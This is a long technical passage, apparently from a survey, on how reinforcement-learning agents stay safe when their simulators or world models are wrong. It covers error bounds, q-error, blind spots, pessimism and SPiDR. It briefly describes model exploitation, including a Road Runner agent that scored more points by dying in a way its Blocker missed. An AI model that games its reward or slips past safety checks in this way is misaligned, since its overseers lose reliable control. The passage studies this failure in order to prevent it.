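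Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. The derivation above lets the simulator misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step. After enough steps, the misplaced shares add up to more than the whole, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability the simulator still has in the right place. This is at least 1 − β/2 after one step, at least (1 − β/2)² after two, and so on. It shrinks towards zero but never goes below it. For any fixed policy, they find that the error is at most

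1/(1−γ) − (1−β)/(1 − γ(1−β/2)).

The earlier argument for extending the bound to the best policies works here too. With β = 0.01, the two bounds give these margins:

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Margin from Feng and colleagues | Margin from Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | excludes nothing | 68 |

A margin of 68 points out of 100 is far too wide for choosing between two good routes. But if the best action is worth 90 and another ends all future reward, we can still use the simulator to rule out the second action.

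Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr found a pair of worlds that reaches it exactly. Leaving aside errors in the reward, one world has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step also has a probability of β/2 of leading to a state that gives no further reward. The first world is much like a simulator that omits a robot's small chance of falling down the stairs. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the robot has a 1-in-200 chance of falling at each time step, and its true value is about 67, while the simulated value is 100.

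*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that further progress has to come from changing how simulators are trained, rather than from better proofs. One option is to focus training on the states that matter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the bound that averages the simulator's error over the states a policy visits in simulation. The simulator then hardly needs to model the stairs to predict how well a robot will do along the far wall, but it does need to model them to rule out the edge route.

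### When the reward leaves out the catastrophe

Deleting low-value actions protects the agent only if a catastrophe lowers an action's value. In the parcel example, the edge route was worth about 6.5 despite its 1-in-100 risk of a fall, and the safe route about 4.3. If the simulator's values are within e = 1 point of the truth, the gap of 2.2 exceeds 2e, so the agent would correctly conclude that the safe route is sub-optimal and delete it.

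A large enough deduction for a fall reverses the order, but it also magnifies the simulator's errors. Suppose the deduction is M points and the simulated probability of a fall can be off by d. The simulated values can then be off by dM. An action with a simulated fall probability of p loses pM points, so when M is much larger than the ordinary rewards, the 2e rule excludes the action only if pM > 2dM. M cancels out, so however large the deduction, the rule can't exclude the action unless its simulated fall probability is more than twice the possible error.

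A constrained Markov decision process tracks safety cost separately from reward, so the agent compares a predicted cost with a fixed limit instead of with another prediction. If the predicted cost exceeds the limit by more than e, the true cost must exceed the limit too. The margin is e because only the prediction can be wrong.

### Excluding dangers and certifying safety

We can apply the same approach to the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the robot follows a fixed policy for H steps. Let δ be the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any next-step event, across all states. This is the *total variation distance*, which is half the L1 distance. In the slippery-floor example, δ is 0.005.

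Imagine running reality and the simulator side by side from the same starting state. At each step, we can match up their random draws so that both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − δ. They then stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. While they are together, either both runs include a catastrophe or neither does, so the two probabilities of catastrophe can differ by at most

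1 − (1 − δ)^H, which is never more than Hδ.

Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024) state this bound for Markov chains in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*. The bound applies here because a decision process with a fixed policy is a Markov chain. They credit the bound to Bian and Abate and give an example that reaches it exactly.

If δ = 0.001 and H = 50, the simulator's predicted probability of catastrophe is off by at most Hδ = 0.05. A policy with a predicted probability of 0.9 therefore has a true probability of at least 0.85, and nobody should run it. A predicted probability of 0 still allows a true probability of up to 0.05, or one catastrophe in every 20 runs.

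Now suppose we can accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per run. To certify a policy with a predicted probability of 0, Hδ must be at most one in a million, so δ can be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸. To reject the policy with a predicted probability of 0.9, Hδ only has to be less than about 0.9, so δ can be as large as about 0.018. That means δ can be about 900,000 times larger for the rejection than for the certification. It is therefore much easier to rule out obviously dangerous policies than to certify that the remaining ones are safe.

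Confirming that a simulator is accurate enough to certify a policy would also take a great deal of data. At 95 per cent confidence, ruling out a single unpredicted event with a probability above 2 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 150 million trials for just one action in one state. Testing the policy directly to the same standard would take about three million trips without a catastrophe, which is also 150 million steps at 50 steps per trip. Checking the simulator by counting events therefore has no advantage over testing the policy directly, and confidence in the simulator's accuracy would have to come from something else, such as well-understood physics.

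Designers can shrink Hδ by simulating fewer steps, but a simulation that is too short will miss the speeding robot's fall.

The bound is often too cautious for long runs. As H grows, it approaches 1 and stops being informative. According to *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025), the actual difference is usually much smaller, because such bounds assume the largest possible error at every step. For example, a run that has already ended can't add more error.

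Spork and colleagues account for this by replacing H with the expected number of steps until the catastrophe has either happened or become impossible. If a parcel trip lasts eight steps on average and the robot is safe once it arrives, a δ of 0.001 means the predicted probability is off by at most 0.008, even if there is no limit on how long a trip can take.

This result holds only if the same states are permanently safe in the simulator and in reality. Otherwise, a tiny error in the simulator's transition probabilities can cause a large error in its estimate of long-run risk. Spork and colleagues describe three states with almost identical transition probabilities, from which the chances of ever reaching a target are 0, 1/2 and 1. Similarly, a simulator may predict that a robot parked near the stairs will stay there forever. If the real robot has a one-in-a-million chance of sliding off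 at each step, it is certain to fall eventually.

### Errors measured as ratios

Database estimates are usually wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed amount, so the rule needs a different form. *Preventing bad plans by bounding the impact of cardinality estimation errors* (2009) introduces the *q-error*, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low. If the true number of rows is 100, estimates of 10 and 1,000 both have a q-error of 10.

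Suppose every estimated loss is within a factor of q of the true loss. If one plan's true loss is R times another's, the simulator may underestimate the worse plan's loss by a factor of q and overestimate the better plan's by the same factor. The worse plan's estimated loss will still be at least R/q² times the better plan's. If a disaster is 1,000 times worse than a good plan and errors are at most tenfold either way, the disaster will look at least 10 times worse. The order stays correct as long as q is below the square root of 1,000, or about 32. With hundredfold errors, the disaster's estimated loss could be a tenth of the good plan's. This is the 2e rule applied to the logarithms of the losses.

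In *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) derive the exact tipping point for C_out, the row-counting formula in Balsa. They leave out the parts the two plans share, because an error there affects both equally. In the recruitment example, the bad plan's total cost is 34 times the good plan's, so the simple rule is safe only for errors up to about sixfold. But the plans differ only in their first joins, whose sizes differ by a factor of 500,000, so the plans' ranking can reverse only if at least one of those two size estimates is off by a factor of about 707 or more.

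The condition is sufficient for a correct ranking but not necessary. The database estimates that Leis and colleagues tested often violate it, but Yang and colleagues found that a simulator using such estimates still removed most of the disastrous plans.

One reason is that the rule allows for the worst combination of errors, in which the simulator makes the bad plan look as good as possible and the good one look as bad as possible. Most errors don't combine this way. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru model them as independent random factors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With that model and a median error of 100-fold, the simulator ranks the recruitment plans in the wrong order about 9 per cent of the time. For two plans whose differing parts have a ratio of 1,000, it does so about 24 per cent of the time. Choosing between the plans at random would be wrong half the time, so even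 these estimates make disasters rarer, but they don't prevent all of them. This is consistent with Balsa's results, since it occasionally chose very slow plans when it had no time limit.

The number of bad options also matters. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took four published estimators, with median errors between 2-fold and about 100,000-fold, and asked which queries would get poor plans. The size of the errors barely predicted this (correlation 0.05). A better predictor (0.54) was how bad the available plans were on average if the optimiser's errors were large enough to swamp the true row counts. When they ran the chosen plans in PostgreSQL, this average again predicted the slowdowns (0.42), while the size of the errors did not (−0.16). When estimates are very poor, an agent with few disastrous options is safer than one with many, even if their simulators are equally inaccurate.

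*Cardinality Estimation in DBMS* (2021) gives one reason why more accurate estimates can still lead to worse plans. Q-error measures the factor by which an estimate is off, so it is the same for estimating 1 row when there are 10 as for estimating 100 billion when there are a trillion. But only the second mistake is likely to make a disastrous plan look acceptable.

Without the condition, the chosen plan can be as bad as the worst plan available. Even with it, the guarantee weakens quickly as errors grow. The 2009 paper proves that if no row estimate has a q-error above q, the chosen plan takes at most q⁴ times as much work as the best one. That is a factor of 10,000 for tenfold errors and 100 million for hundredfold errors. Large slowdowns do occur in practice. In tests of an estimator called *LpBound* (2025), the row estimates from one commercial database led PostgreSQL to choose a plan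 that ran more than 3,000 times slower than the plans it chose with the other estimators.

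## When does a nearly correct simulator fail to warn?

The 2e rule works when the simulator's error is small in every state. But a simulator can be right almost everywhere and badly wrong in one place that nobody has found. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, proved that one such error can make a simulator useless in the worst case.

### One wrong entry

In Jiang's illustration, a robot moves around a grid with a wall across it. The wall has one gate with a reward behind it, and a run ends when the robot hits the wall or collects the reward. The simulator is correct except that it shows solid wall where the gate is, so it is wrong about only one state-action pair, moving forward at the gate. No route in the simulator reaches the reward, so the robot has no reason to try one section of wall before another. If the wall has 1,000 sections, the robot needs about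 500 attempts on average, the same as it would without a simulator.

Jiang's formal proof uses a simpler world, in which the error can be small as well as rare. Suppose the robot faces 1,000 levers, each of which pays 1 or 0. The chance of a 1 is 0.5 for 999 levers and 0.6 for the other. The simulator uses 0.5 for all of them, so it is wrong about one lever, by 0.1. The simulator would be the same whichever lever was the good one, so the robot can't use it to find that lever. The robot has to pull the levers often enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5, which takes a number of pulls proportional to 1,000/0.1², or 100,000, with or without the simulator.

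This is consistent with the bounds for simulators whose error is small everywhere. The simulator's value for each lever is off by at most 0.1, so the 2e rule discards only levers that look more than 0.2 worse than another. All the levers look the same, so the rule discards none. The rule also guarantees that the robot's choice will be within 0.2 of the best, which is true of every lever.

With the wall, the simulator gives the robot no chance of getting through the gate, when in reality it always gets through. This is the largest possible error in a probability, so the bound covers the whole range of values and the rule again excludes nothing. The uniform bounds limit how wrong any entry can be, but Jiang's count of wrong entries doesn't, because even a single wrong entry can be this far off.

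Jiang's theorem is about a missed reward, but a similar construction can hide a danger. Suppose the wall has 1,000 doors, of which 999 lead safely to the reward and one opens onto a staircase. The simulator shows all 1,000 as safe, which is right for 99.9 per cent of them, but no amount of computation inside it will reveal the staircase. A robot that picks one door at random and keeps using it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling, while one that tries every door is certain to fall.

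### When can the agent repair the simulator?

Jiang looked for a condition that would make a simulator with a few errors useful again. It isn't enough for the simulator to predict at least as much reward as is available in reality, although this excludes the wall with no gate. Anyone could build a simulator that meets this condition by guessing where the gate is. If the guess were wrong, the robot would try the gate, hit the wall, correct the entry, and be left with the useless simulator from before.

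Requiring the simulator to be "always optimistic" does work. This means that if we replace any of its wrong entries with the truth, in any combination, the best policy in the corrected simulator must still look at least as good as the best policy in reality. A simulator that shows the real gate and five imaginary ones meets this condition, because the real gate remains however many imaginary ones the robot rules out.

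Jiang's first algorithm finds the best policy in the simulator and runs it in reality. If the policy earns about as much as predicted, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it keeps running the policy and records what follows each action. Once it has enough observations of some state-action pair, it replaces the simulator's entry for that pair with the observed frequencies and plans again. The number of real runs depends on how many entries are wrong, the length of the task and the accuracy required, but not on the number of states. With five imaginary gates, the robot has at most five entries to correct, whether the wall has 1,000 sections or a million.

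A second algorithm is for simulators that nobody can edit. When real data shows that an entry is wrong, the algorithm ends any simulated run that reaches that entry and gives no further reward. This can rule out good actions. For example, if the simulator wrongly predicts that the gate teleports the robot straight to the reward, the algorithm treats the gate as blocked, even though going through it is the right choice.

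Both algorithms have to alternate between the simulator and reality. Jiang proves that an agent that collects all its real data before consulting the simulator can't get the same savings, even if the simulator is always optimistic.

However, these guarantees don't extend to safety. Optimism helps because the robot tries actions that the simulator wrongly makes look promising, and so discovers the errors. But if the simulator is missing a staircase, the robot may discover this by falling down the stairs. The first algorithm also needs many observations before it corrects an entry. The number grows with H⁴/ε², where H is the number of steps in the task and ε is the acceptable loss of value. For a ten-step task with ε = 0.1, that is about a million observations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

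### Dangers the simulator does not represent

An agent cannot correct an entry that the simulator lacks. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) studies dangers that the agent cannot describe. In the paper's example, a car learns to drive in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. On a real road, it has no feature that separates an ambulance from a big white car, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

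A *blind spot* is an observation that could come from several real states, in at least one of which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. For example, an agent may fail to pull over for an ambulance because its simulator represents ambulances and big white cars identically. More training in that simulator can't remove the blind spot, and changing the policy would make the agent pull over for every big white car. Estimates of the agent's uncertainty may not help either, because the agent can be confident and wrong.

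Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the agent's blind spots, so that the agent can ask a human for help. This assumes that the missing feature correlates with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent that can't identify ambulances might learn to ask about large white vehicles. If ambulances looked like a random sample of all traffic, the second model couldn't learn to predict the blind spot.

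The agent gets its evidence from a human in one of two ways:

- With *corrections*, the human watches the agent act and steps in when an action is unacceptable. One such correction proves that the observation is a blind spot, but a lack of corrections proves little. If 1 in 50 big white vehicles is an ambulance, the agent will meet 20 of them without an ambulance about two-thirds of the time.
- With *demonstrations*, the human performs the task and the agent compares each action with what it would have done. A difference may indicate a blind spot, but it may also mean that there were two acceptable actions.

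An algorithm estimates how unreliable these labels are and combines them into a single label for each observation. A classifier then predicts labels for observations the agent hasn't encountered.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this in two video games, with a modified version of each game standing in for reality. In Catcher, the agent learns to catch falling fruit, but the modified game also drops bad fruit that looks the same to it. In Flappy Bird, a bird flies between pipes. Some of the pipes in the modified game are copper, which the agent can't detect, and flying high near them costs 100 points. These are the Flappy Bird results with a lenient overseer, who objects only to the more serious mistakes:

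| How the agent decides when to ask for help | Average reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with each difference reviewed | −373.46 | 5% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |

Corrections removed more than half the loss while the agent asked for help about one time in seven. With the reviewed demonstrations, the agent did worse than if it had never asked, although the labels were more accurate. In the review, the overseer confirmed that many of the agent's differing actions were acceptable, so the agent stopped asking in those places. Without these false alarms to keep it away, it flew on into dangerous places that the demonstrations had never visited.

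Corrections leave a similar gap because the overseer steers the agent away before it reaches the worst states. The agent gets no labels for those states and may not ask for help if it starts close to one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues reduced this problem by estimating which states would have followed each unacceptable action and marking those as dangerous too. In Flappy Bird, this brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks for help.

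A more accurate model of the blind spots doesn't always make the agent safer. In Catcher, the researchers replaced the optimal demonstrator with one that picked any acceptable action. The accuracy of the combined labels rose from 48 to 93 per cent, but the average reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The agent had underestimated how common blind spots were, so it asked for help 15 per cent of the time instead of 29.

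The overseer in these experiments was a program that knew the true value of every action and responded instantly. The comparison of demonstrators in Catcher also used 50,000 labels. Real people would provide fewer labels and respond more slowly, so the results don't show that the method is ready for use in a car, though they do show that agents can learn to recognise some blind spots.

### Why optimisation seeks out errors

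A simulator that catches nearly every danger can still be unsafe if the agent searches for the plan that looks best. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, of which 100 are dangerous, and the simulator rejects 95 of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. That leaves 905 plans, of which 5 are dangerous. An agent that picks one of these at random has a 0.55 per cent chance of choosing a dangerous plan.

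Now suppose the five missed plans take forbidden shortcuts, such as cutting across the top of the stairs. They are faster than the safe plans and the simulator doesn't detect the danger, so an optimiser will pick one of them every time.

The risk grows as the agent compares more plans. If it picks 10 of the 905 plans at random and takes the one that looks best, it makes a dangerous choice about 5 per cent of the time. If it picks 100, it does so about 44 per cent of the time. The simulator rejects 95 per cent of dangerous plans in all of these cases. If the missed plans looked worse than the safe ones instead, a full search would never choose them. The risk therefore depends on how attractive the missed dangerous plans look, as well as on the rejection rate.

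Dangerous plans often look attractive in a simulator that omits the danger, because precautions tend to take time or effort. The simulator still counts these, so the careless plan appears to get the same result faster or more easily. The Road Runner agent had a similar incentive when it found a way to die that its Blocker didn't recognise, since dying let it score more points.

Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The problem is old, and *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (2023) cites several earlier works that showed it, including Jiang's. It has become more important as agents train inside world models, which can be unreliable in situations their training data doesn't cover. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes extreme cases in which an agent finds a course of action that earns an unrealistically high reward in the model but fails in reality. Another survey, *World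 Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), names exploitation as the failure mode of using a world model to train or guide a policy.

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a policy for a battle game with ten heroes trained entirely inside a learned world model, in imagined stretches of 1,400 game ticks. It gradually learned to stop fighting. When the researchers ran it in the real game, its kills, deaths and wins fell together, but nothing they measured inside the world model revealed the problem.

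They fixed this by repeatedly retraining the world model on the policy's newest real games, which corrected the model in the situations the policy now reached. They also kept the policy close to the version that had done best in real games, and replaced that version only when a new one won on fresh games. The final policy won 70.2 per cent of its real games on one of the two sides. The repair resembles Jiang's first algorithm and shares the limitation that the agent must make its mistakes in reality before anyone can correct the model.

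Planners don't always exploit a simulator's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses a world model to plan a short distance ahead and replans after every step. In a task where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, its predicted and actual rewards were close across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that the short horizon is probably the main reason and that frequent replanning may also help. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes planning, which uses the model's predictions to choose the immediate action, from training in imagination, which spreads the model's errors through the policy.

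A robot can also fail when its world model is right. A review of *GreenWAM* (2026), a model that both predicts video and controls a robot, examined 20 failures in familiar scenes and 20 in altered ones. In 19 of the 20 familiar-scene failures, the model had correctly predicted what would happen, but the robot acted anyway. In one of these, the model predicted that the robot would not release a block. A check on the predicted outcome might have caught these failures.

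In the altered scenes, 13 of the 20 failures came from errors in the model's perception. Sometimes its prediction differed from what happened, and sometimes the robot grasped the wrong object, as the model had predicted. A check that relied on the same perception could easily miss these failures. The simulator is least helpful in unfamiliar scenes, where the robot most needs a warning.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) found substantial gaps in how well seven world models reproduced a robot's errors, the stage of the task at which it failed, and the scene changes that turned success into failure. A world model might therefore predict a robot's overall success rate well and still be wrong about which situations are dangerous.

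### Learning to explore from a simulator that fails

When a simulator's best policy fails in reality, the simulator may still be useful for learning how to explore. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) propose this use in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, arguing that exploring takes less precision than succeeding. A robot arm may need an exact sequence of movements to push an object to its target, but it can learn a lot about the object by bumping into it.

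They illustrate this with a task that works like a combination lock. At each step the agent chooses between two actions, and only one keeps it on the path to the end. What happens at the end determines which policy is best. The simulator is correct about the path but wrong about the end, so its best policy leaves the path immediately. An agent that follows this policy with occasional random actions will almost never reach the end. Even if all its actions were random, it would make 20 correct choices in a row only about once in a million attempts. But a policy trained in the simulator to reach the end will also reach it in reality, where the agent can discover the error.

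The general method trains a set of policies that together visit as many kinds of situation as possible in the simulator. In reality, the agent follows one of these policies up to some step and then acts at random for the rest of the run. It repeats this for every switching point and uses the data to learn a new policy. It then tests both the new policy and the simulator's best policy in reality and keeps the better one.

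Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the number of real runs then grows polynomially with the length of the task, whereas it can grow exponentially when the agent starts from the simulator's best policy and adds random actions. The agent can get as close to the best real policy as it likes, even though the simulator stays wrong. The theorem requires the simulator's error at each step, measured as total variation distance, to be no more than

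λ/(64dHA³),

where H is the number of steps, A is the number of actions, d is the number of features needed to describe the transitions, and λ measures how easily policies in the simulator can reach every combination of features.

The condition on the simulator's error is very strict. With ten features, ten steps and four actions, λ can be at most 0.1, so the error can be no more than about 1 in 4 million. The number of runs guaranteed to be enough is also enormous, since it grows with the sixteenth power of the number of steps, H. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether the condition on the error is necessary.

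The method worked in practice without such an accurate simulator. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to push a puck from the centre of a surface to its edge. Policies that solved the task in the simulator failed on the real arm, even after training with varied friction. The arm then continued learning in reality. It failed in all six trials when it started from the simulator's best policy and used that policy to collect data, but succeeded in all six when it collected data with 15 exploratory policies from the simulator. Exploratory policies also sped up learning and raised the final success rate in a simulated hammering task where the nail's position and stiffness were well outside the training range.

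This exploration is not always safe. The exploratory policies are meant to reach every kind of situation, which on the landing could include the top of the stairs. If the robot then picks one of four directions at random, it has a 1-in-4 chance of rolling off on its next move. But Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that without random actions, even exploratory policies that cover the simulator well can fail to collect the data the agent needs in reality.

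Their main theorem limits the number of real runs but includes no safety constraint to limit the harm done during them. This didn't matter in their experiment, where a bad push of a puck only meant another attempt. A shield could block exploratory actions that look dangerous in the simulator, but it would miss any danger the simulator leaves out. It would also block some of the random actions that the proof relies on, so the guarantee of efficient learning might no longer hold.

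## How can a learner allow for errors in its simulator?

A learner rarely knows where its simulator is wrong, but it can plan as if outcomes will be worse than the simulator predicts. Researchers call this *pessimism*. The learner judges an action by a plausible bad outcome instead of the expected one, so it misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Designers can build pessimism into the simulator itself, derive it from disagreement among several simulators, or apply it to competing hypotheses about the world. Each method comes with a guarantee that depends on an assumption about how wrong the simulator can be.

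### A simulator that errs on one side

In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) taught a search-and-rescue robot to cross a wooden pallet. The robot runs on tracks and has smaller tilting tracks, called flippers, at the front and rear. It drove forward at a constant speed for 30 seconds while a policy consisting of six numbers set the flipper angles. The reward was the distance covered.

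One approach requires the physics simulator to be *cautious*, meaning it may raise false alarms but must never miss a danger. If the simulator meets this requirement, every policy it passes is guaranteed to be safe.

Such a simulator is difficult to build. Pecka and colleagues propose adding noise to its inputs and outputs. Where an influential parameter is unknown, such as how well the tracks grip the ground, they also propose running the simulator with several values and keeping the worst outcome. Suppose the parcel robot has to brake before the stairs and nobody knows how slippery the landing is. The simulator runs with four levels of grip. The robot stops 60, 40 and 10 centimetres short of the top step at the first three levels and goes over it at the fourth. The simulator therefore rejects the policy, even if the landing is probably carpeted and the robot would probably stop in time.

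In the pallet task, the simulator rejected any run in which the robot tipped over, landed hard or hit something with a delicate part such as a sensor. The learner searched for a probability distribution that would produce safe policies at least 80 per cent of the time. It usually fell short, because the safe policies formed a complicated region that the distribution could not match well. This didn't endanger the robot, because the researchers drew policies from the distribution one at a time and ran only those that passed the simulator.

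The simulator was less accurate about rewards. The policies that scored well in simulation averaged 0.80 there but 0.73 in their first ten real runs. The learner then updated its reward estimates on the real data, while still using the simulator to rule out unsafe policies, and the next ten runs averaged 0.85.

Pecka and colleagues report that learning was safe. But 20 runs without an accident are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the case for safety depends mainly on the assumption that the simulator is cautious. They estimated the robot's weights and friction by hand, and they accept that the method works only if the simulator includes all the important interactions. Taking the worst of several values also accounts only for the values tried. If a robot is stable with low grip and with high grip but tips over in between, testing the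 two extremes will miss the danger.

### Planning for the worst and training on the average

*Robust optimisation* uses the worst case to train a policy as well as to check it. Designers specify a set U of possible worlds, and the learner has to

maximise the lowest V_r(π, p) over all p in U, subject to V_c(π, p) ≤ ξ for every p in U,

where V_r and V_c are the policy's reward and safety cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process, but now depend on the world p. If reality is one of the worlds in U, the policy respects the limit in reality.

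Searching for the worst-case world at every stage of training takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for faster methods. For example, *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* constructs worst-case "virtual" transitions from the agent's ordinary ones. But *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes robust methods as difficult to scale and usually requiring considerable changes to training software.

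Most roboticists use *domain randomisation*. They train the policy in many versions of the simulator, each with different values for uncertain parameters such as friction or motor strength. To account for safety, they can require the average penalty for unsafe behaviour across these versions to stay below a set limit.

A policy can meet a safety limit on average across versions of the simulator and still be dangerous in one of them. Suppose the robot falls on every trip across one of ten simulated floors and never falls on the other nine. Averaged over the ten floors, it falls 0.1 times per trip, so the policy meets a limit of 0.1. But if the real floor is like the one where it falls, the robot will fall on every trip.

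The simulators may also all be wrong in the same direction. In an example from *SPiDR*, an agent chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and safety cost forever. For instance, the probability of reaching this state might be 0.51 for the first action and 0.50 for the second in every simulator, but 0.52 and 0.51 in reality. If the safety limit allows at most 0.51, the learner chooses the first action because it earns more and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality, that action breaks the limit, and only the second would have met it. This can happen however small the simulators' error is.

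### Charging for disagreement

SPiDR, which stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation", keeps the randomised simulators but adds a charge wherever they disagree. At each step of training, n versions of the simulator predict the next state, and the learner replaces the safety cost c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a).

Here v(s, a) is the variance of the predictions, summed over all the numbers that describe the state, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts.

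Suppose four simulators predict how far the parcel robot will roll after braking. On carpet they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres, which gives a variance of 0.005. On polished stone they predict 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4 metres, which gives the same average but a variance of 0.1. With λ = 2, braking on carpet adds 0.01 to the safety cost and braking on stone adds 0.2, even if the robot falls in none of the simulations. If the limit is 0.1 for the whole trip, the robot has to stay off the stone or cross it in a way that makes the predictions vary less.

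To justify this penalty, we compare a policy's cost in simulation with its cost in reality. Let D(s, a) be the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real next states, which is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes when we pair them as closely as possible. Let L be the most that the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

Now imagine a run that follows the simulator for the first t steps and reality after that. If we delay the switch by one step, the state after that step shifts by D on average, and the expected future cost changes by at most L · D. That change lies t + 1 steps in the future, so we discount it by γ^(t+1). If we keep delaying the switch, we turn a completely real run into a completely simulated one. Adding up the changes gives

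real cost ≤ simulated cost + the expected sum over all steps t of γ^(t+1) · L · D(s_t, a_t),

where the states and actions come from the simulated runs. It would therefore be enough to add γ · L · D(s, a) to the cost of each step. The paper's own penalty is larger still by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). If the enlarged cost stays within the limit in simulation, the true cost stays within it in reality.

Calculating D requires data from reality, so SPiDR uses λ · v in its place. A further theorem supports this substitution by showing that, with high probability, D is at most a constant times v, plus an allowance for error that the simulators share, plus terms that shrink as n grows. The theorem assumes that reality is close to the average of the simulators, and that their predictions never collapse to a single point.

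As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, after training entirely in simulation:

- A fast remote-controlled car had to reach a target without hitting tyres placed as obstacles. The safety cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a crash cost more than a gentle touch. Leaving the arena also had a cost.
- A four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, had to follow changing commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, because extreme positions can make the legs collide, which may cause a fall or damage the robot.

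Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. On both robots, plain domain randomisation met the safety limit in simulation and greatly exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR stayed within the limit. SPiDR's more cautious policy also earned more reward on the car, because the car trained with plain randomisation often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost a similar amount of reward from simulation to reality.

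A robust method called RAMU followed the commands in 12 per cent of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR completed every trial. RAMU trained in a single version of the simulator with its default settings, and the researchers suspect that the lack of randomisation explains the failure. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of robust optimisation in general.

The SPiDR paper also tested two simpler ways to make domain randomisation safer. In one simulated test, widening the range of the car's throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not stop the policy from breaking the limit. On the real car, training with stricter limits, down to zero, lowered the cost but did not make the car safe, partly because the learner could not find a policy that met a limit of zero. A stricter limit also adds the same margin everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds the most margin where its simulators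 disagree.

The results show that SPiDR can keep an average cost below a limit on a real machine, but not that it can prevent a catastrophic action. The Go1's limit was set well short of the point where damage occurs, so the robot could exceed it now and then without harm, and five or ten trials are too few to detect a rare disaster.

### When the simulators agree and are all wrong

Every simulator may leave out the same hazard. For example, designers might vary the floor's grip and the parcel's weight but forget that the carpet has a loose edge at the top of the stairs. If all the simulators then predict the same harmless outcome, the variance is zero, and so is the penalty, whatever the value of λ. SPiDR's theory excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always vary by some minimum amount. SPiDR explains that without this condition, the variance would underestimate any mismatch.

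Disagreement between simulators can still help with some errors in features that nobody thought to vary. In one simulated test, the car trained with a model that ignored the forces between its tyres and the ground, then drove in a model that included them. SPiDR was the only method that met the safety limit. A measurement from another task, balancing a pole on a cart, suggests why. The simulators disagreed most when the pole was almost upright, where a slight push in either direction leads to very different results. Any small error matters there, including one the simulators share. The variance therefore partly measures how sensitive a situation is, so it may miss a loose carpet that no simulator includes if the carpet lies where nothing else is sensitive.

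The choice of λ is also partly a guess, because λ has to cover the error that the simulators share. As and colleagues first pick values that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary safety cost. On the real robot, they start with the largest of these values and lower it until the measured cost is close to the limit, using real data to recover performance. However, safety in the first real run depends on how well the engineers judged the simulator's accuracy.

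*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) disturbs the agent's actions instead of varying the simulator's parameters. If a robot learns to stay safe when nudges disturb its steering, it may also cope with a heavier load or a slippery floor, because these also change where an action takes it. The nudges can be random, or an adversary can choose them to cause as much harm as possible.

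A *guide* first learns to move around a simulator safely, without a task to perform. A second agent, the *student*, then learns the task in a new environment. If the student does anything counted as unsafe during a run, the guide takes over. This limits further harm, but it would come too late if the first unsafe event were a fall down the stairs.

Under their theorem, there is some distance δ such that a guide that is safe in every world within δ of the simulator is also safe in every world the student might face. The proof sets δ to the distance between the simulator and the furthest of the worlds the student might face. The theorem assumes that the two environments have the same actions, that the guide observes everything relevant to safety, and that the possible worlds lie within a bounded distance of each other. It doesn't give a value for δ, and researchers can calculate how much disturbance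 corresponds to a given δ only in special cases, so Zubia and colleagues chose the amount of disturbance by experiment.

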